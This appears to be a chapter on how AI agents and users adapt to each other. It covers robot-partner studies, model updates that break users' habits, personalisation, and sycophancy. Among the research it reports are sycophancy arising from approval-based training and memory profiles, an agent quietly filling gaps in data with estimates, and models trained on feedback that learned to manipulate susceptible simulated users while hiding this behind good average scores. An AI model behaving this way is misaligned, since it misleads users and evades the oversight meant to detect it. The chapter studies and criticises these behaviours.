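In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) studied a robot that tries to get its partner to switch from a worse way of working to a better one. They extended a model from *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, by Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues. In their main example, a person and a robot called HERB carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that HERB faces the door, which gives its forward-facing sensor a clear view, or so that HERB faces away. A person who doesn't know about the sensor may prefer to have HERB face away. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

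In the bounded-memory adaptation model, each way of doing the task is a mode. When the partners are in different modes, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability *α* and otherwise keeps their own. This probability measures the person's adaptability, from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who switches at the first disagreement. The model is called bounded-memory because it assumes that people react only to the last few steps, which keeps the calculation manageable.

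The robot can't observe *α*, so it starts with a probability for each of five values (0, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%) and revises these as it watches the person. A planning program then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. In the experiments, the robot always tried its own way first. It continued that way if the person seemed willing to switch, and otherwise adopted the person's way.

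The length of the memory mattered. In a pilot study with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed that people react only to the previous step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot switched modes back and forth. The robot gave way at the same time as the person, and when the person returned to their original choice, the robot mistook this for following its lead. With a memory of three steps, the robot could recognise that the person was returning to their original preference.

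### Ten steps of work

The sales figures example shows when trying to lead is worthwhile. Suppose ten steps of work remain. Each step scores 1 if both follow the agent's way, 0.6 if both follow the user's way, and 0 if they disagree. If the agent follows the user's way from the start, the total is 6.

If the agent insists once, the first step scores 0. With probability *a*, the user switches and the other nine steps score 9. Otherwise the agent complies and they score 5.4. The expected total is

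9*a* + 5.4(1 − *a*) = 5.4 + 3.6*a*,

which is more than 6 when *a* is above one sixth, or about 17%. The agent doesn't need to think that the user will probably switch, because insisting loses only 0.6 if it fails and gains 3 if it works.

With *n* steps left, the threshold is 1.5/(*n* − 1). It rises as the work goes on because less time remains to benefit from the better way. With three steps left it is 75%, and with two it is 150%, so insisting is never worthwhile at that point.

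Suppose the agent starts by treating the five values of adaptability as equally likely. The average chance of a switch is 50%, so the agent should insist. If the user refuses, low values become more likely and the average falls to 25%. That is above the 19% threshold for insisting with nine steps remaining, so the agent should insist again. After a second refusal, the average is 17% but the threshold has risen to 21%, so the agent should give way. The table compares this policy with two simpler ones.

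| What the agent does | User never switches | User switches at half of disagreements | User always switches | Average over the five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies at once | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Insists up to twice, then complies | 4.8 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Insists throughout | 0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 6.4 |

An agent that insists throughout does slightly better with users who switch half the time than the mixed policy does, but it achieves nothing with users who never switch.

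### How people responded to a robot that leads

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. They nudged participants towards the worse way by telling them the table already leaned in that direction, and excluded anyone who initially preferred the robot's way. Of those who worked with the adaptive robot, 57% ended up using its way, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. Participants found the adaptive robot more trustworthy than one that always insisted on its own way, although this difference was only just significant and satisfaction didn't differ measurably.

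In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), 51 people used a joystick to direct a robot arm towards one of two bottles. This setup is closer to working with a software agent, because only the arm could move anything. A robot rewarded only for the task would have ignored the joystick, so the researchers gave it 11 points for the better bottle, 10 for the other, and a penalty of up to 0.32 for each step on which it seemed to be working against the person. Just over three steps at the full penalty cancelled the better bottle's one-point advantage.

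In the last of three trials, 9 of the 16 people with the adaptive robot chose the bottle it favoured. Only two of the 17 people whose robot followed their lead ever changed bottles. People trusted the adaptive robot more than one that never gave way, and not significantly less than the one that followed their lead.

In two further experiments with HERB, most people who had held out against the robot once did so again, an effect the model leaves out. When 43 people repeated the table task, only 13% of those who had held out the first time switched, even though they had come to trust the robot more. Another 58 people carried the table and then had to pass HERB in a corridor. Of those who had held out with the table, 79% held out again. Several, including one who wrote "so I stood my ground", explained that they expected HERB to give way as before.

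When the robot gave way, people learned that refusing works. The model can't represent this because it treats adaptability as a fixed trait, whereas these people were adjusting to what they had learned about the robot. An agent that expects to work with someone for a year would have to count this lesson as a drawback of each concession. People can also adapt without copying their partner. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, describes people who change their actions as they discover what a robot can do, but don't adopt its way as their own.

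### When leading respects the user

The calculation assumes that the agent knows how good each way is. In the bottle study, the experimenters asked people which bottle they wanted and then declared the other one better. An agent can't decide the scores like that. The user might paste in sales figures because the database also contains salaries that the agent shouldn't read. In that case the scores of 1 and 0.6 are wrong, and a refusal is evidence of that. In the model, a refusal is only a sign of stubbornness. An agent that respects the user has to consider both explanations, and it can most easily tell them apart by asking the user.

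Leading is also easier to justify when the user has chosen the goal and the agent influences only how to reach it. HERB and its partner, for example, had the same goal of getting the table out of the room. Trying to change what users value is harder to justify, even if the same calculation would favor it.

The user must also be able to refuse without losing much. People who worked with the robot that always insisted could finish only by giving in, which is close to coercion. Insisting is much harder to justify for an agent that can talk, since it can follow the user's way while it proposes its own. Suppose that reading the proposal takes 0.1 off the score for the first step, which is then 0.5 instead of 0. The expected total becomes 5.9 + 3.6*a*, so the proposal is worth making if the user has even a 3% chance of accepting it.

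What an agent says can strongly affect whether people adapt to it. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, repeated the table task with 151 people. When HERB stayed silent, 60% switched to its way. When it could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% did, but the increase was not significant. When it could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone did. People trusted the robot that gave instructions about as much as the silent one, but many doubted the robot that said it knew best. Leaving out "I think" to make the claim more assertive didn't remove the doubts.

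Nobody could check the explanation in this study, so the result does not show that agents should give instructions and skip explanations. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast this explanation with those in a study of driving, in which giving a reason, such as an obstacle ahead, improved people's performance, while announcing only that the car was braking made it worse. A user can evaluate a reason like "the pasted figures leave out last week's refunds" but not "I know best." The complete success of the instructions is also a reason for caution, because people who follow every instruction will also follow the bad ones.

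### Training an agent with partners that adapt

Nikolaidis and colleagues programmed their robot with assumptions about how people give way. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn this from practice. They used a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks work on opposite sides of a divided kitchen. The cooks have 40 steps to deliver any one of three salads, and every salad needs one ingredient from each side. They can't talk, so each cook has to work out from the other's movements which salad they are making.

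One way to prepare an agent for a partner who learns is to train two agents together. In this game, agents trained that way succeeded every time with their own partners but only 18.75% of the time with unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar pairs often failed even when both agents had settled on the same salad. Biswas and colleagues infer that agents trained together had developed private signals unrelated to cooking.

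Nested training avoids this by building up partners in levels:

- Level 0 consists of three fixed cooks, each of which makes one salad and ignores its partner.
- Level 1 consists of agents that learn to work with all three fixed cooks, and so learn to adapt. The researchers then freeze them, which means that their weights stop changing. They can still react to a partner during a game.
- Level 2 is the final agent. It trains with ten level-1 partners without being told which one it has.

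Since the partners' weights don't change while the agent trains, the agent and its partners can't invent a private code together. Biswas and colleagues prove this under certain assumptions, including that the partners don't already have such codes for the agent to learn.

They tested six agent designs with ten adaptive partners that were new to all of them. When the agents had trained only with fixed cooks, they succeeded in 35–63% of games. With nested training, the same designs succeeded in 68–92%. The researchers' own design rose from 63% to 82%, but a rival design rose from 35% to 92%, the best result, so the training contributed more than the design.

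The agents' behaviour suggests why it works. Level-1 agents learned to wait, committing to a salad after their fixed partner in 85.5% of games, but two agents that both wait make no progress. The level-2 agent had practised with partners that wait and learned to go first, which it did in 79.6% of games. Agents that had trained only with fixed cooks went first in 23–46% of games, which often led to deadlock. As with the pedestrians, the solution is for the partners to take different roles.

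A harder version of the game had six salads, and each partner could make only two of them. The agent couldn't just lead, because the partner might be unable to follow. The NestRL agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it while it watched. Partners who could use the ingredient responded after about 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who couldn't. The agent succeeded in 77% of games, and the other designs in 28–41%. That comparison is less fair than the first, because in this version the other designs had trained only with fixed cooks.

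Biswas and colleagues also tested an agent built on the language model GPT-6.1, which had no training in the game. It read a description of the kitchen and chose from actions such as picking up or chopping an ingredient. With fixed cooks, it succeeded every time. With adaptive partners who could make every salad, it succeeded in 89% of games, because it could choose a salad and the partner would follow. With partners who could make only some of the salads, it succeeded in 33% of games, rising from 16% in the first game with the same partner to 46% in the fifth.

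The language-model agent was therefore much better at leading than at adapting to a partner's limits. But the ban on talking removed its best tool for learning those limits. In ordinary work, it could ask the partner which salads they can make. The result is more worrying for limits that users can't easily report, such as how much of a long analysis they can check.

25 people played with the NestRL agent and with PACE, the strongest competing agent. They delivered 79.6% of the salads with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Results with NestRL improved over the five games of a round, while those with PACE stayed flat. People also rated NestRL as more adaptive, giving it 4.4 out of 7 and PACE 2.6.

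These results show that practice with adaptive partners can help an agent work with people, at least in short games with a clear goal. It's unclear whether such practice also helps a pair escape from a poor convention, because all the salads earned the same reward. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. Any training method therefore has to rely on an assumption about how partners learn, and NestRL relies on the assumption that people reason about the agent roughly as level-1 partners do.

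Developers of language-model agents could borrow this idea. Their simulated users have goals that never change, so they are more like the fixed cooks. A simulated user who gradually came to trust the agent, or gave up on it, would let the agent practice with a partner who changes.

### Sudden shifts and shared records

In these games, the partners had to agree on one of a few known options, but real pairs also invent ways of working. In three studies from the doctoral thesis *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, van Zoelen (2025) watched people develop such ways with a robot that a person secretly controlled, a virtual agent that learned from rewards, and a physical robot that learned the same way.

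The pairs' progress was usually uneven. They fell into a stable strategy, which van Zoelen calls a collaboration pattern, and kept to it until something in the task made them jump to another. With the two learning machines, the pattern was visible in both the person's behavior and the machine's learned policy. But one partner would often drift away from a pattern that worked, and some teams never performed well. Van Zoelen suggests this may be because the partners had no way to talk about what they were doing.

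*Becoming Team Members*, a 2021 paper by van Zoelen and two colleagues, describes learning together as two alternating stages. First the partners adapt to each other, often without noticing. Then they become aware of what has changed by discussing it. A user and an agent that have drifted into working paragraph by paragraph have completed only the first stage. The second would begin if the agent asked, "You usually send one paragraph at a time. Would you rather I drafted the whole report?"

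Van Zoelen then gave people a tool for recording a pattern that worked, so that the machine could use it again. Teams with the tool improved more over time than teams without it, and people rated the collaboration much more highly. However, the advantage disappeared in more complex situations. The tool also encouraged people to act as operators and give the machine orders, and the pairs stopped adapting to each other.

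Van Zoelen saw this as a loss because the research was about partnership. But a user who has found a good way to produce a monthly report may not want to keep looking for new ones, and may be right to record the method and tell the agent to follow it. This becomes a problem when the situation changes and neither the user nor the agent is still looking for a better way.

### Adaptation and predictability

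Partners in a joint task need to predict each other, since neither can plan their part without some idea of what the other will do. They also need to agree to work together, be able to redirect each other, and share enough common ground to understand each other's signals. Adaptation supports some of these requirements and can undermine others. An agent that changes course when the user objects is easy to redirect. But the more often it changes on its own initiative, the harder it is to predict, and users who can't predict it have less reason to adjust their habits to it.

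Airline pilots have sometimes been unable to tell what highly automated flight controls were doing or would do next. Such a system can also adapt well to ice on one wing, compensating for it without drawing attention to it. The pilots then misunderstand the state of the flight. They may notice the problem only when the system is near its limit, and then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control.

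Suppose an agent prepares a sales report from a database that starts to deliver incomplete figures. The agent fills the gaps with estimates without telling the user, so the report looks the same and the user keeps relying on it as before. If the agent mentioned the estimates in a short message, the report would be less smooth, but the user could predict the agent's behavior far better.

Users can predict an agent that changes its behavior if they know the rule it follows, such as "it changes the layout only when I tell it to". The learning thermostats described earlier were hard to live with partly because owners couldn't tell which of their actions the devices would learn from. By contrast, the people who stood their ground against HERB had understood its rule for giving way very well. A simple rule of this kind makes an agent easy to work with but also easy to push around, which matters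 most where the agent shouldn't give way at all.

### Updates that break what users have learned

The agent can also change because its developer replaces the model. For the user, this can be more disruptive than the agent's learning, because nothing in their work together explains the change. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the team perform worse.

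In one setting, an AI makes recommendations and a person decides whether to accept them, gradually learning when the AI tends to be wrong. Suppose an agent writes 100 sales reports and makes a mistake in 20 of them, always in the regional table. The user has learned to check that table carefully and trust the rest, so all 100 final reports are correct. The developer can now update the agent in one of two ways.

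| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports right before the user checks | 80 | 90 | 87 |
| Reports with a mistake in the regional table | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Reports with a mistake elsewhere | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Reports right after the user checks | 100 | 94 | 99 |

Update A is more accurate than Update B but does more harm, because six of its mistakes are in places the user no longer checks. The team's result falls from 100 to 94, although the agent's own score has risen by 10 points.

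Bansal and colleagues use "compatibility" to mean how well an update fits what users have learned from the previous version. One measure is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. If the old version also made the remaining mistakes in the regional table, update A keeps 74 of the 80 correct reports (92.5%) and update B keeps 79 (98.75%).

In three areas where mistakes are serious, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates. A method that minimises total errors treats new and old errors alike, so they propose an extra penalty for new ones. If each new error adds *λ* to the total, update A scores 10 + 6*λ* and update B scores 13 + *λ*. The developer will choose B whenever *λ* is above 0.6. A larger *λ* protects users' habits but sacrifices some accuracy.

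Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) points out that the usual ways of updating models ignore how people have learned to trust and use them. Different users have learned different things, and someone who never looks at the regional table won't care about new mistakes there. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore fitted the penalty to each user. Choosing the best of eight methods for each user improved the balance between accuracy and compatibility by 12.7% on average. But one method improved the balance by 71.9% for one type of user and worsened it by 20.7% for another, so a developer would need to test a personalized update on each user's past cases before relying on it.

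This work is about models that give a single answer to each case. A language-model agent can change in more ways at once, such as how often it asks questions or how much it does before it reports back. Its mistakes are also harder to count, so a developer may not know which ones are new. The problem is probably at least as serious for these agents, because their users develop many habits about what to delegate, what to check and how to phrase a request.

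### Announcing, slowing and limiting changes

The simplest remedy is to tell users what has changed. In the example, the message "this version makes fewer mistakes in regional tables but sometimes gets the headline total wrong" would let the user shift their checks to the headline total, and the team could get all 100 reports right again. Announcing only that the new version is more accurate would do harm, because it would encourage the user to check less. To find out what to tell users, a developer has to run both versions on the same tasks and look for cases that only the old one gets right.

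Announcing changes is less useful when they come often. If a user needs about 50 reports to learn where a version goes wrong, and the developer replaces each version after 40, the user never catches up. This is less of a problem for Cursor Tab, whose developers retrain it every couple of hours, because each suggestion is small and the programmer sees it before accepting it. An agent that works alone for an hour gives its user fewer chances to notice a difference. Its developer could collect changes into occasional updates and let users finish a project with the version they started with. Urgent repairs, such as closing a security hole, shouldn't wait for the next update.

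Slower updates also delay improvements, so it makes sense to restrict changes only where users rely on the old behaviour. For example, an agent can get better at finding errors in data without moving the report columns that a user's spreadsheet reads automatically. Users can mark what must stay the same, and developers can turn these marks into tests that every update must pass. The penalty for new errors also discourages unwanted changes, but it does so during training, where it is less visible.

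When developers update the model, they also need to protect what the agent has learned about each user. Written notes can carry over, although the new model may follow them differently. Developers can't simply move an adapter to the new model, because it was trained to fit the old model's weights. They have to train a new adapter from saved sessions and compare it with the old one on the user's past tasks. Otherwise, an update can erase months of the agent's adaptation while the user keeps working as if it were still in place.

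## What should not change to suit the user

Some of an agent's behaviour should not depend on the user, however much the agent has learned about them. Suppose the user with the monthly sales report is convinced that bad weather caused a fall in sales, while the figures show that sales fell just as much where the weather was fine. The agent has a year of notes recording that this user likes short, friendly summaries and dislikes being contradicted. It can use these notes to choose its wording, but it should give this user the same explanation for the fall that it would give anyone else.

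### Delivery and content

Tone, detail, pace, initiative and working methods are mostly safe to personalise. The agent should keep the same factual claims, honesty about its own work, safety limits and core values, such as concern for people outside the conversation, for every user. For the sales report, the division might look like this.

| The agent may adjust | It should keep the same |
|---|---|
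| How gently it rejects the weather theory | The conclusion that the figures don't support it |
| How long the explanation is | The main evidence against the user's view |
| How often it asks before acting | The ban on sending salary data outside the company |
| The order in which it checks the figures | The duty to report a check that failed |

As a rough test, two users who ask the same question with the same evidence should end up with the same picture of the facts. Sometimes facts about the user are part of the evidence. Income tax rules differ between Norway and Japan, and a safe dose of a medicine can depend on age. An agent may therefore use a user's profile to change an answer when the profile affects which answer is correct, but not when it only indicates what the user would like to be true.

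Style and content are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. If a user wants two-sentence summaries, the agent may leave out the sentence that contradicts the weather theory. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) lists omission, hedging that implies agreement, and matching the user's certainty among the ways a model can endorse a mistaken claim, and an agent can do all three without making a false statement.

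### Where developers draw the line

OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants from its models in a public document, the Model Spec, which it rewrote in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has a level that determines who can change it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that only OpenAI sets the root-level rules. Users can switch off user-level principles by saying so, and context alone can override the guidelines. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example that asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz summarises the new version's several pages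 on context as telling the model to adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which it calls its "final authority" on the character it wants for its model Claude. The company uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts. Mowshowitz thinks the two documents differ mainly in that OpenAI writes rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character. Rules are easier to look up and test, but like contracts, they can leave gaps in cases nobody foresaw. Good character is supposed to cover those cases, though its results are harder to predict. But OpenAI also wants its models to exercise good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

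Developers and critics don't always agree on what counts as style. OpenAI removed passages on loving humanity and being curious when it retired most of its style guidance, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

Other objections apply to fixing any character at all. One company's idea of good character reaches hundreds of millions of people who had no say in it, as does any mistake in it. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, accepted that ethical disagreement is real but argued that people across cultures share some ethics, such as a dislike of being manipulated. Her argument supports fixing a short list of values better than it supports fixing a detailed personality.

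Some users may not want much personality. *Bridging the Socio-Emotional Gap* (Rani, Berntsson Svensson and Feldt, 2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners, who saw AI models as intellectual teammates rather than social partners. They missed practical abilities, such as adapting to context and negotiating who does what, more than human-like emotion.

A value can be the same for all users without being permanent, which partly answers the worry about mistakes. Developers can revise it openly, for everyone, after criticism. When an agent instead drifts towards each user's opinions, nobody else can see the change.

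### How approval becomes agreement

Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them or matches their views instead of what is accurate or in their interests. Developers can cause it unintentionally by training a model on users' ratings. If users rate agreement slightly higher than correction, training makes the model agree more often, including when the user is wrong.

Suppose that in every 100 messages, users make 80 true claims and 20 false ones. They approve of 90% of the answers to their true claims. When their claims are false, they approve of 70% of the answers that agree with them and 50% of the answers that correct them. A model that always agrees gets 72 + 14 = 86 approvals, and one that corrects every false claim gets 72 + 10 = 82. Training on approval alone therefore favours the model that always agrees, even though users approve of half the corrections.

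A second signal can prevent this. If the developer adds *w* points for each accurate answer, correcting a false claim earns 0.5 + *w* points on average and agreeing with it earns 0.7, so correcting scores higher whenever *w* is above 0.2. With *w* at 0.3, the model learns to correct people. If the developer then adds other signals that reduce accuracy's relative weight to 0.15, the model learns to agree, even though nobody decided that accuracy should matter less.

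### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's account of this failure, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering users.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each had looked beneficial separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may give encouragement a thumbs-up and regret following it a month later, but the rating stays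 positive. Neither statement gives figures for how much each change contributed.

The tests before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch because the evaluations and user feedback were positive. Users' approval had helped cause the problem, so it was a poor way to detect it.

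By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* presented tests of how well models follow the Spec.

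### How much people reward agreement

Ratings may favour agreement less than this episode suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. In HH-RLHF, paid workers picked the more helpful answer. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website compared models, and in Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more, equally or less agreeable than the alternative.

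| Collection | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So the difference depends on who gives the ratings and what they are judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that approving of warranted agreement can still do damage if a model learns from it that agreement in general is rewarded.

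Developers also use language models to grade answers during training, and the grading instructions can have the same effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write rubrics for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that emphasised or suppressed each of 20 qualities. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for a quality agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 37.9% for those trained with a neutral rubric and 36.9% for those trained against the quality. The gap grew steadily during training and was in the same direction for all 20 qualities. However, the researchers had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to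 cause sycophancy. With 20 random qualities, the effect went in both directions.

### Memory, profiles and long conversations

A model can also become more agreeable after training because of what it reads about the user. In 2025, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase. Experiments since then have found such an increase in many models.

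For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American college students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then presented five models with ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, and each account ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done something wrong.

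The models were given no context, a student's full conversations, or a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | With the conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
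| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations in three of the five models. One reason may be that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgements matched the majority judgement of human annotators 81.5% of the time, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

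Jain and colleagues also found that political explanations moved towards the students' views, by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views from the conversations. GPT 4.1 Mini described those views at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with plain chat history across five models and found more sycophancy with the memory systems. The step that extracts notes from conversations contributed substantially to the increase. That step can lose the limits of a preference, as the jazz and airport examples showed. It could also keep a user's opinion and drop the discussion that cast doubt on it.

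In the largest of these experiments, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, written to invite agreement. The researchers had labelled the claim in each message in advance, for example as invalid or contested, so that they could count only inappropriate agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The rate rose for all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

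A profile of someone else made little difference, so the effect depends on what the profile contains. A long conversation about science and mathematics reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points, while long conversations with personal content raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from a different person. Length alone therefore doesn't seem to cause the increase. In the study of students, however, two models became more agreeable after long synthetic conversations with no information about the user.

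These increases are much smaller than the largest ones in the students' study. The two studies used different models and different standards, and asking for reassurance after a quarrel probably encourages agreement especially strongly. Anthropic's analysis of its own users also suggests that sycophancy depends on the subject. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and called these two subjects exceptions.

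Models also agreed more with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, which makes those users the most likely to keep mistaken beliefs. Without any profile, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% when the user signalled little openness to disagreement and 14.0% when the user signalled a lot.

### When the agent can change what the user wants

In the cases so far, the user's preferences stayed the same and the agent catered to them too eagerly. An agent rewarded for satisfying preferences can also gain by changing them. The assistance game described earlier leaves this out because the user's goal is fixed.

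Suppose the user wants each sales report to explain why sales changed. This is difficult, and the agent's reports satisfy the user 60% of the time. A list of cheerful highlights is easier to write but would satisfy this user only 30% of the time. If the agent delivers highlights anyway and praises them, the user gets used to them after two months and is then satisfied with 95% of them. The table gives the expected number of satisfactory reports out of ten.

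| Standard | Agent keeps writing explanations | Agent switches to highlights |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants when each report arrives | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| What the user wanted at the start | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| What the user wants at the end | 6.0 | 9.5 |

An agent trained to maximise users' satisfaction at the time of each report will learn to switch to the kind of report they prefer. It can learn this without planning to manipulate anyone, because trial and error will favour whatever scores best. A user survey would also show an improvement, even though the company would no longer get explanations of why sales fell.

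The switch produces a higher total score than explanations only from the fourth report onwards. Over three reports it scores 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.95 = 1.55, compared with 1.8 for explanations. A developer could therefore limit the problem by rewarding the agent only for short-term results. But this would also discourage useful long-term work, such as teaching the user to read a difficult chart, and it wouldn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Training methods that reward results several turns later, like the one used to teach models to ask questions, give an agent more opportunity to learn influence with delayed benefits.

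Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the reward function can change over time, and the agent's actions can affect how. They showed that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward an agent for influencing people in ways those people may not want.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, later found such behaviour in language models trained on the reactions of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what training on feedback can produce, but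 not how often real people are manipulated this way.

### Whose preferences count

If preferences can change, a developer has to decide which ones the agent should serve. The user's earlier preferences are a natural choice, because the agent can't have tampered with them. By that standard, switching to highlights is clearly wrong. But people also change their minds for good reasons. A user who used to love pie charts but has since learned how badly they show small differences wouldn't want the agent to keep producing them.

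An agent that serves the user's present preferences respects their change of mind and does what most users expect. But it treats all changes alike, whether they came from a good argument or from two months of praise for highlights. Of the standards in the table, this is the one that rewards the agent for the switch.

A third option is to serve the preferences the user would have after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. This handles both examples well, but nobody can observe such preferences, so the agent has to predict them. It can then excuse almost anything by claiming that the user would approve on reflection. The agent also partly determines which facts the user reflects on.

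Carroll and colleagues compared eight formal definitions of alignment for cases where people's preferences change. Each either permitted undesirable influence or made the agent too cautious to be useful.

OpenAI tries to take account of both what users want now and what they would want on reflection. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec, the company rejects both models that optimise for "immediate approval" and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. Its example is a user who is about to send an angry email and might regret it. The model can point this out and help the user think, but it shouldn't treat its guess about the user's later opinion as the user's decision. So the agent with the sales report could say that highlights would leave out the reasons for the fall, and then write whichever version the user picks.

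This doesn't help when the influence is gradual, because no single decision shows it. Another safeguard would be to ask whether the user would still accept a change after learning how it came about. A user who switched to highlights would probably accept the change if the reason was that the board had stopped reading the explanations, but probably not if the agent had steered them there because highlights were easier to write. We can use the same question to separate teaching from manipulation, which Bratman's condition on meshing plans only partly excludes.

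### The case for adapting

An agent that does not adapt to its users still makes choices for them, because its default tone, level of detail and degree of caution will suit some people better than others. A default that fits the average user can be wrong for almost everyone in some respect. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

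Refusal can be paternalistic too. Suppose someone has finished a first novel and asks only for encouragement, because detailed criticism has made them give up twice before. An agent that insists on listing the faults puts its judgment of what the writer needs above the writer's own. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI tried to avoid paternalism by placing as many instructions as possible at the level that context can override. Askell told Axios that we like people to look out for us "without being paternalistic".

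This is a strong argument for adapting the delivery and for letting users decide what kind of help they get, but a much weaker one for adapting factual claims. The agent can praise the novel's dialogue and leave the faults for later, but if the writer asks whether to quit a job because the book will surely sell, the writer needs more than encouragement. Askell thinks saying "something that's hard to hear" can be a way of caring for a person, as long as it isn't harsh.

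An agent that challenges everything to avoid sycophancy will waste the time of users who are right. Claims about faith or personal experience often don't call for correction, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave them separate labels instead of forcing them into "valid" or "invalid".

In response to its own failure, OpenAI promised both to steer the model away from sycophancy and to offer more personalization. Given the later findings about profiles, more personalization can make sycophancy harder to avoid.

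### Testing an agent with different profiles

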